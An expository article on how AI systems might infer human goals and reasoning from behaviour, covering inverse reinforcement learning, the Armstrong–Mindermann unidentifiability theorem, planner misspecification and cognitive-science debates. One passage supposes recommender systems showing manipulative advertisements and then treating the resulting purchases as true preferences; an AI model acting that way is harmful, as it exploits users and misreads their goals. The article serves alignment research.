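# How AI systems can infer human reasoning that they cannot observe

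## What is hidden when an AI observes a person

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists all try to work out how people think from what they do. An economist infers what shoppers want from what they buy, and a social network picks stories and advertisements for its users based on their past behaviour. The spread of artificial intelligence (AI) has made this problem more important, because people now delegate tasks to AI systems and developers train those systems on human judgements. In both cases the system needs some model of how a person thinks, and it can build that model only from the person's actions and words.

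### Why alignment depends on human judgement

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people want them to. In 2026 Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), argued that the human side of this effort deserves far more study than it gets. Human judgement enters at every stage: people curate the training data, state the preferences that a model learns from, audit the system and oversee it while it works. The paper names five bottlenecks in this supervision:

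- People's judgements are biased and shift with context.
- Their values differ, and they dispute one another's.
- They have limited attention and can review only so much.
- They have a limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise.
- They cannot verify work that lies beyond their own expertise.

The training process usually receives a person's rating without the reasoning behind it. If developers could see how each judgement came about, they could give ratings based on careful checking more weight than guesses, and biased or hurried judgements would do less damage. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* describes a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. The judges rate the code anyway, and their ratings train the model. When many judges tend to make the same mistake, collecting more ratings does not average it out.

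### What an AI can see and what it cannot

The evidence an AI can observe about a person can be fairly rich. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked 416 people the kinds of questions that come up in overseeing AI, such as whether a plan of action is unsafe or whether a model is being deceptive. For each of 35,613 judgements, they recorded the answer, the rater's confidence on a five-point scale and the response time.

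The recorded answers do not show whether a rater worked out an answer or adopted a suggestion. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from an AI model, in random order and each with a short rationale, before giving their own. On questions the model got wrong when it answered alone, the majority view was right 36.7% of the time among unaided raters and 20.6% among raters who saw the candidates. Shi and colleagues did not run this as a controlled comparison, so the drop may have other causes, but an obvious possibility is that some raters adopted a suggestion without working through the question. Timing and confidence give only a hint of which answers were adopted this way.

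The reasoning steps, beliefs and goals behind a person's answer are all hidden, and an observer can easily mistake one for another. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) illustrates this with a small map of places to eat. A walker takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe when a shorter one would have led her past a donut store. She may have avoided the donuts because she knew they would tempt her. She may have set out for the noodle shop, unaware that it had closed. Or she may just like long walks. An observer would see the same path whether the explanation was self-control, a false belief or her tastes.

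Some current systems deal with this by considering several explanations at once. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) describes a system that watches people browse the web. For each action, a language model writes several one-sentence guesses at the belief behind it, and a later step looks for the combination of guesses that best fits the whole session. In one session of 33 actions, someone searched for a particular bicycle tail light, compared handlebar tape and read reviews. The method can rank the guesses by plausibility, but it cannot establish from the clicks that the shopper held any of those beliefs.

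### Policies, planners and reward functions

Researchers use a few terms to separate what an observer sees from what lies behind it. A *policy* is a full description of what an agent does in every situation, but not why. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pictures it as a lookup table that lists every sequence of observations a person might have and what the person would do after each. No observer ever has the whole table, but imagining it is useful.

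A *reward function* is a numerical description of what an agent wants, giving each outcome or action a score. A *planner* is the procedure, with all its biases and limits, that turns those wants into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the connection as

p(R) = π

where R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy. Any pair (p, R) that yields the observed policy is a *decomposition* of it. The observer knows something about π and wants to find R, so there is one equation with two unknowns.

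Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Researchers usually make it tractable by fixing the planner p in advance. The simplest assumption is that people always choose what is best for them. A weaker and very common assumption is that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose better options more often, with random noise but no systematic bias. In the standard formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(αV), where V is the option's value to the person. Choices are random when α is zero and approach perfection as α grows. Once p is fixed, the behaviour constrains the reward function R, but these constraints are only as good as the assumption about p.

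The notation also assumes that there is an R to find. In the workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues deny that human values form a coherent and unchanging target. They point out that adding an irrelevant option can change which of two others a person prefers, and that values change over time. The notation can still hold if the planner p is allowed to contain any quirk, including such context effects, but p then becomes enormously complicated.

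A *cognitive model* predicts a person's decision and states the steps by which the person reaches it. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with two stages. The decision-maker first edits each piece of information, for instance by ignoring it or by reducing a number to "none" or "any", and then combines the edited pieces into a choice. A model is *cognitively faithful* when its steps correspond to those the person uses. This is a stricter requirement than having the correct planner, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as only a mapping from wants to policies. Two people could have the same planner but use different steps to get from wants to policies.

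### Predicting, reasoning alike and doing better

How much of a person's hidden reasoning an AI has to recover depends on what the model is for. To predict a person, the policy is enough. A system that forecasts someone's next purchase doesn't need to know why they make it, and the purchase will show whether the forecast was right. Prediction is harder in situations unlike any the system has seen. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived bounds on what an agent might do in a new environment, assuming that some internal model of the world guides its behaviour. These bounds limit how precisely any system can predict the agent from behavioural data alone.

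A different aim is for the AI to reason as the person does. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many people want this from an AI that makes high-stakes decisions on their behalf. One of their examples is a physician whose hospital requires an AI to decide which dying patient will receive a kidney. The physician might prefer an AI that weighs the case as they would to one that reaches similar decisions in a way foreign to them. The AI then needs a cognitively faithful model, not just an accurate policy, so it becomes worth collecting evidence about the physician's steps, such as what they look up first or say while deciding.

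The most ambitious aim is for an AI to achieve a person's goals better than the person does. Christiano argues that accuracy, ordinarily the measure of a good model, is not enough for this aim, because a perfectly accurate model of a person leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To improve on the person, the AI has to know where to depart from what they would do. It therefore needs a theory of mistakes, an account of which parts of the person's behaviour serve their goals and which parts get in the way.

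The other two aims, predicting behavior and modeling reasoning, don't require such a theory. A predictor can simply reproduce someone's errors, and a faithful model of their reasoning includes their shortcuts as steps, whether wise or unwise. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A model with no notion of temptation can predict the smoking very well and wrongly infer that the person values smoking. The error doesn't show in the model's predictions, but it matters when an assistant uses the model to decide what would be good for the smoker.

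In practice, the aims can overlap. The physician in Keswani and colleagues' example gets an AI that decides as the physician would "whilst calm and rested". To do this, the AI must distinguish the physician's considered habits from the effects of fatigue, which requires a theory of mistakes, though a modest one. Christiano accepts that a simple error model is good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one point to another, but doubts that it would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

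### Two rules for choosing a patient

An invented case shows which of these gaps more evidence can close. It draws on *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 20 members of the American public about who should get a donated kidney. Among those who thought a patient's dependants were relevant, some cared only whether the patient had any, while others gave priority to patients whose dependants were young.

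Suppose an AI watches a member of a hospital committee choose between pairs of patients. Two numbers describe each patient: the years of life the patient would gain from a transplant and the number of dependants the patient has. The AI considers two hypotheses about how she decides. Under rule A, a patient gets one point for gaining more years than the other patient and one point for having any dependants. Under rule B, a patient's score is the years gained plus four times the number of dependants. Under both rules, she chooses the patient with the higher score.

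| First patient against second (years, dependants) | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) against (8, 0) | 2 to 0, first | 14 to 8, first |
| (12, 0) against (8, 0) | 1 to 0, first | 12 to 8, first |
| (10, 1) against (8, 3) | 2 to 1, first | 14 to 20, second |

The AI learns nothing from the first two comparisons about which rule she follows, because both rules favour the other patient whenever the one with fewer years to gain has no dependants. A thousand more comparisons of the same kind would not help. The third comparison is enough to distinguish the rules, because they favour different patients.

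A few well-chosen questions can then narrow the answer quickly. If she picks the second patient, that eliminates rule A, but the weight of four on each dependant is still a guess, since any weight above one gives the same three choices. Offering her (11, 1) against (8, 2) tests whether the weight is above three, and (13, 1) against (8, 2) tests whether it is above five. More generally, Amin and Singh (2016) proved in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner that can place an agent in any environment and watch what it does there needs only a small number of experiments to determine the reward function as far as possible.

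Robots can look for such revealing moments while they work beside people. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that keeps a probability for each goal its human partner might have and updates it after every action. For each state of the task, the robot computes how much the person's predicted next action differs between the candidate goals. States where the predictions differ widely are worth reaching. Probabilities also suit people better than a single decisive test, because people act inconsistently and sometimes change their minds. In the kidney interviews, 4 of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the conversation.

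Some of what remains hidden after this questioning is harmless. Multiplying every score under rule B by ten doesn't change any choice, so no experiment could reveal which scale the committee member uses. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability and compare it to choosing whether to count in dollars or cents.

Her choices cannot reveal which steps she follows. She might add up a total for each patient and compare 14 with 20. Or she might reason that the second patient has two more dependants, that this counts for eight years, and that eight years outweigh the two the patient lacks. Both procedures give the same answer for every possible pair of patients. The difference matters if the AI is supposed to reason as she does, not just predict her choices. It may then help if she thinks aloud, or if the AI tracks which numbers she looks at and in what order.

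The hardest case concerns her goals. Suppose that she picks the first patient in the third comparison and that all her other choices also fit rule A. She may be choosing exactly what she wants, because she cares whether anyone depends on a patient but not how many people do. Or she may care about every dependant, as in rule B, but simplify difficult decisions by reducing the number to "any", which leads to a mistake whenever the shortcut changes the result. The first explanation combines rule A's scores with a planner that makes no mistakes, and the second combines rule B's scores with a planner that takes the shortcut. Both give the same choice for every possible pair of patients. Yet in the third comparison, an AI trying to serve her goals should give the kidney to the first patient if the first explanation is right and to the second patient if the second is right.

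Amin and Singh's result does not apply to this problem, because they assume that the agent behaves optimally. Asking her may well be a good approach, but Christiano's lookup table already contains her answer to any question, and that answer would fit either reading. If she says that with more time she would have counted the children, she may be reporting a real lapse or giving an account of herself that sounds better than the truth. Trusting her considered statement over her quick choice means making a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as a person's goal or mistake that observation alone cannot supply. This one is reasonable, and people make it about each other all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some such assumption is unavoidable, even for an observer who knows the whole policy and prefers simple explanations.

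## Theory: what complete knowledge of behaviour leaves undetermined

To isolate the difficulty of inferring what a person wants, Christiano poses the *easy goal inference problem*, in which an observer has unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of the person's behaviour. The observer must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano still considers the problem wide open, and he thinks it stays hard even when the person is imaginary and makes simple decisions in a toy world.

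Nothing in the table marks which entries are mistakes. Machine learning usually makes progress by reducing prediction error, but here the error is already zero. Existing theories mostly treat human error as random noise added to sensible choices, whereas human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution. Christiano says that if there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, it is probably reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to pursue for them. He doubts that listing all the ways people fall short of their goals would be easier than writing a complete model of their behaviour. Cognitive science might supply an answer one day, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

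### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a formal version of this suspicion. In their setting, a policy π assigns one action to each situation, a reward function R gives scores between −1 and 1, and a planner p is any function from reward functions to policies. The observer knows the policy and the workings of the world perfectly, and looks for pairs (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

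Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Every reward function is consistent with π under this planner, so knowing everything a person would ever do does not rule out any of them.

The same gap appears if the observer works with probabilities. To judge how well a reward function explains the behaviour, it needs

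P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. The last term is how plausible each planner was before any behaviour came in, and the behaviour cannot supply that. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's principle that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

They single out three absurd decompositions that fit any policy. A single choice can illustrate all three. On a rainy morning, a woman takes her umbrella when she could have left it at home.

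| Decomposition | Score for taking | Score for leaving | Planner's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | Take it, whatever the scores |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever she does | 1 | 0 | Pick the higher score |
| Both signs reversed | −1 | 0 | Pick the lower score |

All three decompositions predict that she takes the umbrella. But an assistant that believed she was indifferent would have no reason to do anything for her. An assistant that accepted the greedy decomposition would hand her the umbrella, and one that accepted the decomposition with both signs reversed would hide it.

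The greedy decomposition looks worse as the policy covers more of her life, although it looks like common sense for this one choice. If she forgets the umbrella in a cafe that evening, the reward function gives a score of 1 to leaving it there, because that is what she did. The decomposition never treats anything she does as a mistake, so an assistant that relied on it would help her to forget things. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that some systems may already reason this way when they show people manipulative advertisements and infer from the resulting purchases that people really like the product.

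The usual measure of how much an AI loses by acting on the wrong reward function is *regret*, the value the best policy would have achieved minus the value the AI's policy achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for reward signals that may be corrupted. The result is that, whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

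In the umbrella example, the largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when the AI picks an action worth −1 and the other was worth 1. If the AI always packs the umbrella, its regret is 2 when her reward function scores packing it at −1 and leaving it behind at 1. Tossing a coin minimises the worst-case expected regret, reducing it to 1, half the maximum. This bound doesn't show that such a reward function is likely, but an observer that assumes nothing about planners has no grounds for calling it unlikely.

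### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a habit known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this habit favours absurd decompositions. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. The argument has four steps.

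1. Every decomposition contains the policy. Given a program for p and R, one more short instruction, "apply p to R", produces π. So no decomposition can be much shorter than the shortest program for π.
2. Each of the absurd decompositions consists of π and a few extra instructions, such as "score 1 if the action matches π" and "pick the highest score". All three are therefore close to the minimum length.
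3. Reversing both signs of the *correct* decomposition costs almost nothing. The result predicts the same behaviour and is about as short, but it has the person seeking whatever she in fact wants to avoid.
4. A sensible decomposition is longer than the absurd ones, because it contains information that is not in the policy.

The last step is a conjecture, supported by examples. In one, from experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they bid for goods such as chocolate. Most observers would say that the digits distorted the bids and have nothing to do with what people want. That explanation has to specify how large the distortion is, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it differs between bidders. The greedy decomposition needs none of this. It assumes that each bid reflects what the person wants,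 so a person with high digits wants to pay more for chocolate, and no bid could contradict it.

People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In the Allais paradox, many people make a pair of choices between gambles that together violate standard decision theory. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which answer was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible decomposition therefore reflects the views about rationality of whoever made it, as well as the person it describes.

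Even if the conjecture is false and the correct decomposition is the shortest of all, its mirror image would be only a few symbols longer. A preference for short programs would therefore barely separate what a person wants from the exact opposite.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length does not exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similar in length would exclude all three absurd decompositions. But a combination that uses the indifferent decomposition in some situations and the greedy one in the rest could meet this requirement and would be just as absurd.

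### Are the premises fair?

The simplicity results depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct decomposition of human behaviour and every rival takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their results fail in such a language, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Their results require a language in which a few operations are short, such as flipping a sign or finding the largest of several numbers, and ordinary programming languages qualify. A language designed to favour the correct decomposition would be little help anyway, since its designer would already have to know what people want.

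A more natural objection is that the theorem counts any function as a planner, even one that ignores what the person wants. The observer could assume that people usually do better by their own standards than they would by acting at random. This excludes the indifferent decomposition, because with zero reward no action is better than another. It also excludes the reversed ones, in which the person does badly nearly all the time. The greedy decomposition remains, because its planner is perfect. To exclude it, the observer must also assume that people sometimes make mistakes, and decide when they do. Both assumptions are sensible, but the observer did not learn them from the behaviour.

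People infer each other's goals quickly and with a good deal of agreement. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity. This seems right, but sharing these assumptions does not make them correct, and they are not universal. In 1984, Joan Miller found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour.

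### Where normative assumptions could come from

The theorem does not establish how much an observer has to assume. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, would settle the rest. One short candidate, from online discussion of Christiano's problem, is that people reason with limited computing power. If someone loses a bet about a distant digit of pi, an observer who assumes this can infer that she could not work out the digit, whereas one who assumes perfect choice has to conclude that she wanted to lose. The assumption is useful, but it would not obviously explain why people's social security numbers should affect how much they would pay for chocolate.

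Another option is to define a person's goals as whatever she would want if she had more information and more time to think. Less ambitiously, developers could correct only those human limitations that might let an AI cause a catastrophe. An AI might avoid catastrophe without knowing which of two city plans its users would prefer.

Developers might not have to write the assumptions down. People already have models of one another that separate what someone wants from the mistakes they make, and an AI that learned to make the same judgements would acquire the assumptions in those models too. It might find the models by looking inside the person, as a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann suggests. Alice has a very strong hand, Bob is betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter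 Bob by letting him win, and have guessed from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two goals are opposites, but both lead her to call.

If Alice were a computer program, her code might show what she wants. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she is playing for money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is *below* one half, she wants him to win. This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no variable names. Evidence about how someone decides, which later sections discuss, can therefore narrow the possibilities, but someone still has to interpret it.

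The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner doubts that there is a single right model of a human for an AI to find. A model in which people always act in their own interest assigns them clear values, but it implies that people value driving without a seat belt. Allowing for laziness and bias makes the model more realistic, but each allowance adds ways to fit the data and makes the values less certain. Steiner used to think that training the right kind of model to predict people would make it learn their values automatically. He now suspects that any model flexible enough to learn human values is also flexible enough to predict people in some different way. He would prefer to train AI explicitly to think about people as people do, in terms of beliefs and desires. But a score for how well an AI does this would be complicated, and if developers had to use machine learning to obtain the score, the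 same problem would apply to the learned score.

This is a serious objection to hoping that the assumptions will emerge without anyone supplying them, but a weaker objection to supplying them deliberately, since people seem to manage with assumptions that are neither complete nor fully consistent.

### When the steps of reasoning are hidden too

Behaviour can also leave undetermined the steps by which someone reaches a decision, as it did for the committee member with two ways of comparing patients. Psychologists faced this problem in the 1970s, in a dispute over what happens when people picture something. Some held that the mind stores a mental image much like a picture, as points laid out in space, while others held that it stores abstract statements, such as "this line meets that one at a right angle".

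Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not decide between them. Any theory of thinking has to specify both a form of representation and the processes that work on it, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Suppose the picture theory encodes what a person sees as a picture, transforms it by some process T and reads off an answer. Let f be a translation from pictures into statements that loses no distinctions, so that f⁻¹ translates back. A rival theory can store statements and use the process

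T* = f T f⁻¹,

which means translating back into a picture, applying T and translating the result into statements again. The rival gives the same answers through matching steps. If each step also takes the same time, it predicts the same reaction times.

Anderson worked this out for an experiment in which people decided whether a tilted letter was normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, the mind rotates a grid of filled and empty squares a little at a time until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored copy. In the rival theory, the mind holds a list of lines, lengths and angles, and changes the angles a little at a time. The rival theory makes the same predictions without the awkward step of going through pictures.

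Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that Anderson's theorem did not support so broad a conclusion, because differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. The objection has merit for speed, because Anderson could guarantee equal reaction times only by assuming that the rival could carry out its extra translations fast enough. He accepted that knowledge of the brain might rule this out, and made an exception for decisive physiological data. His result, like the theorem about planners, is strongest when any process is allowed, however strange or fast.

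A similar dispute had a more encouraging outcome. In 1966 Saul Sternberg had people search a short memorised list and found that reaction times rose in a straight line with the number of items. This looked like *serial* processing, in which the mind checks one item after another. If each check takes 40 milliseconds, four items take 160. Sternberg ruled out one kind of *parallel* processing, in which the mind works on all items at once and at full speed, because reaction times would then level off as the list grew. But Townsend (1990) explains in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that this did not rule out parallel systems with limited capacity. If four items share the capacity one item would have alone, each takes four times as long, and they all finish together after 160 milliseconds.

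A different kind of experiment helped where more lists of different lengths would not have. In it, the researcher finds two manipulations that each slow down just one of two processes. Suppose each process normally takes 100 milliseconds and each manipulation adds 50.

| Arrangement | Neither slowed | One slowed | Both slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 200 | 250 | 300 |
| Both at once, both must finish | 100 | 150 | 150 |
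| Both at once, either is enough | 100 | 100 | 150 |

In the serial arrangement, the two delays add up. When both parallel processes must finish, the second delay adds less than it would alone, because it overlaps with the first; when either process is enough, it adds more. Real reaction times vary from trial to trial and the contrasts are less stark, but Townsend reports proofs that whole classes of serial and parallel models differ in these directions.

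The method depends on each manipulation affecting only its own process. *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions* describes a partial check, in which reaction times in the mixed conditions should fall between those in the easiest and hardest ones. Even so, the evidence does not always point to only serial or only parallel processing. In *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces*, most observers' results resembled one or the other, but some fell in between. *Distinguishing between parallel and serial processing in visual attention from neurobiological data* (Li, Kadohisa and colleagues, 2020) reports signs of both in recordings from monkeys' neurons, with parallel processing early in a trial and serial processing later.

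Accuracy can also distinguish serial from parallel theories. *Evidence of Serial Processing in Visual Word Recognition* reports an experiment in which people briefly saw two words and had to judge the meaning of both. They did so badly that they seemed to recognise only one word and guess the other, and they were more likely to be right about one word when they were wrong about the other. *Visual word recognition* finds that a parallel process could have produced these results, but only if people divided their attention so unevenly that they almost ignored one of the words, in which case the parallel theory would barely differ from the serial one.

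Steps should be easier to recover than goals because serial and parallel processing are different events in the head, and can leave different traces if a researcher looks in the right place. But whether a choice was a mistake also depends on a standard for judging it, which a more precise record of the events does not supply.

### Two studies of artificial agents

Researchers can specify what is hidden in an artificial agent, then work out how much of it an observer could infer from the agent's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues did this mathematically for beliefs. They made the observer's task easier by assuming that the agent chooses optimally, that it pursues a known and measurable outcome, and that it has correctly learned what its actions do in its training environment. Even under these assumptions, the agent's behaviour can leave its beliefs about how the world works undetermined.

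In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also matters. Two models of the disease agree on everything observable in training. The AI then moves to patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one model, the first treatment succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80%. Under the other, the first succeeds 80% of the time and the second 40%, so the first is now the better choice. Someone who has observed only the training behaviour cannot know which model the AI has learned, so they cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

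Behaviour does narrow the possibilities. Without any data, the advantage the AI expects from the second treatment over the first could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and the training data reduce this range to between −0.4 and 0.8. Watching the AI in several environments can tighten the range further. But if the AI learns only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, its past behaviour does not rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues also proved that behaviour limits how much harm the AI could believe its decisions cause, but can never establish whether it believes they are fair, meaning that a patient from another group would have fared equally well. The ranges would be wider still for people, who often choose badly and whose goals are not known in advance.

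In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule had a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play a text-based dungeon game under 36 profiles. Each profile combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine "belief systems" taken from the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons*, which sorts characters as lawful, neutral or chaotic and as good, neutral or evil. Starace and Soule then trained neural networks to identify the profile from records of play, which included the text of the agent's actions and its questions about the surroundings.

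The networks identified the motivation 98% to 100% of the time. For the belief system, the best recurrent network, which reads a record step by step, was right 24% of the time, and a transformer, which can compare distant parts of the record, was right 34% of the time. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The difference between motivation and belief system makes sense because an agent that wants wealth keeps picking up treasure, but an agent may help a stranger out of compassion, because the rules require it, or to keep a balance between good and evil. Evil characters were easier to recognise than good ones, with average accuracies of 43.0% and 30.5%.

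These figures don't show how much behaviour can reveal in principle. The transformer had only about 21 million parameters, and Starace and Soule say they cannot tell whether the records lacked the missing information or their networks failed to extract it. The labels also may not reflect the agents' values, since they are only the instructions in the model's prompt. One "chaotic evil" agent, offered power over helpless prisoners, reported the abuse to the authorities, and the scoring system rated this 0.9 out of 1 for fitting the agent's profile. If a prompt doesn't make an agent act on a belief system, no observer could recover that belief system from the agent's actions.

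The results also depended on which model was playing. When the same networks judged games played by three other language models, their accuracy fell to between 11.4% and 21.5% on belief systems and to about 60% on motivations. Even the near-perfect result for motivations came from networks trained on thousands of games labelled with the correct answer. To label records of a person's life in the same way, someone would first have to decide what that person wants.

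## Theory: how errors in a model of human thinking distort inferred goals

An AI that infers someone's goals has to assume some planner, and any planner simple enough to write down is at least slightly wrong about people. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. A model whose assumptions about behaviour are false is *misspecified*, however well it fits the data. The practical question is whether small errors in the planner can cause large errors in the inferred goals.

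### How a wrong planner produces wrong goals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's actions, using an assumed model of how the person makes decisions. For each candidate reward function, the AI calculates how likely the model would be to produce the observed actions. It then chooses the candidate that makes those actions most likely, or gives each candidate a probability.

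The assumed planner is usually Boltzmann-rational. When an action has later consequences, its value has to include them:

Q = reward now + γ × (expected value of what follows)

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(αQ), where α again measures how consistently the person picks the better option. With two options, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the first is α times the difference between their Q values, so an observer can infer the difference from the person's choices.

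Suppose a woman often chooses between a snack now and a dinner two steps later. The snack is worth 4 to her and the dinner 10, and α is 1. She is short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.5, so the dinner is worth only 10 × 0.5² = 2.5 to her when she decides. That is 1.5 less than the snack, so she takes the snack 82% of the time. An AI that knows the snack is worth 4 can correctly infer the difference of 1.5 from her choices, but its estimate of the dinner's full value depends on the discount factor it assumes.

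| Assumed discount factor | Inferred value of the dinner |
|---|---|
| 1 (no short-sightedness) | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 10 |

An AI that models her as a noisy optimiser who is not short-sighted concludes that she prefers the snack to the dinner. It would give her the snack even if both were ready now, although she would then choose the dinner more than 99% of the time.

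Watching her for longer only makes the AI more confident that the dinner is worth 2.5. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes a method that first learns to predict behaviour and then recovers a reward function from the predictions. It bounds the error from each step, assuming that people choose the way its model says they do. If they don't, the method still yields a well-defined reward function, but that function may not match theirs.

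A wrong value of α does much less harm. If the AI assumed that α was 2 and had no independent information about the snack's value, it could explain the same choices by halving both rewards, to 2 and 5. The dinner would still have the higher reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same rescaling to extend its guarantees to demonstrators who are more or less random than the AI assumes. It excludes demonstrators who never choose at random, because their choices lack the randomness that makes the reward identifiable.

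### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a more accurate planner always brings the inferred goals closer to the truth. They described a reward function by one or more numbers θ, such as the value of the dinner. They measured the planner's error by its *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the person's behaviour, which is zero when the planner gives every action its true probability.

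Their first result, a discouraging one, concerns actions that vary continuously, such as how far to turn a dial. However small a divergence from the assumed planner one allows, some possible person within that limit would produce a squared error in θ of more than half the maximum.

One of their examples has settings from 0 to 1. A person with θ near 0 prefers low settings, and a person with θ near 1 prefers high ones. The AI sees a single choice, exactly 1, and infers that θ is near 1. But the person's θ is near 0, and she vastly overrates a tiny range of settings around 1. If the range is narrow enough, she rarely chooses a setting in it, so her overall behaviour barely differs from what the AI assumed. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, since the overrating has to affect exactly the actions the AI happens to observe and not neighbouring ones.

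Their second result rules out quirks of this kind and gives a guarantee:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The bound on the expected squared distance between the inferred θ̃ and the true θ* is proportional to the divergence between the person's policy π* and the assumed policy π̃, averaged over the situations the person gets into.

The guarantee requires both policies to be *strongly log-concave* in θ. Roughly, once an action starts to become less attractive as a reward rises, it must not become more attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. The constant c measures how sharply the behaviour singles out one value of θ. If the divergence is 0.01, the bound on the squared error is 0.02 when c is 1. When c is 0.01, the bound is 2, which is no help if θ must lie between 0 and 1.

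The condition can fail even in a simple task. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which the value of moving up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who sees the person move up has two separate ranges of θ to choose from.

The bounds can also be very loose. For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues proved that the divergence is at most

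2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where γ̃ is the assumed discount factor and γ* the person's own. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.9, this comes to 1,200. So it guarantees that the error shrinks as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, but not that the error is small.

Experiments were more reassuring. In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could head past patches of lava to a distant goal or take a nearby reward worth 1. The AI had to infer the value of the goal. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, and others underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction. In both cases, when the AI's model of the person diverged only slightly from the person, the error in the inferred value was also small.

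Hong and colleagues then used the video game *Lunar Lander*, in which the AI had to infer the location of the landing pad from how someone flew. They recorded 10 people playing and trained a model to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The AI inferred the location more accurately as the researchers shifted its model of the pilot from a near-perfect one towards the imitation of these players. This result is encouraging because it comes from real people's mistakes, though the AI had to infer only one number.

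### Which errors a planner can tolerate

A second analysis, Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It argues that distance between reward numbers is a poor measure of error. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing which actions are best, while a tiny reward and a tiny penalty are numerically close but make opposite actions best. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank all possible policies. The distance between the functions is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

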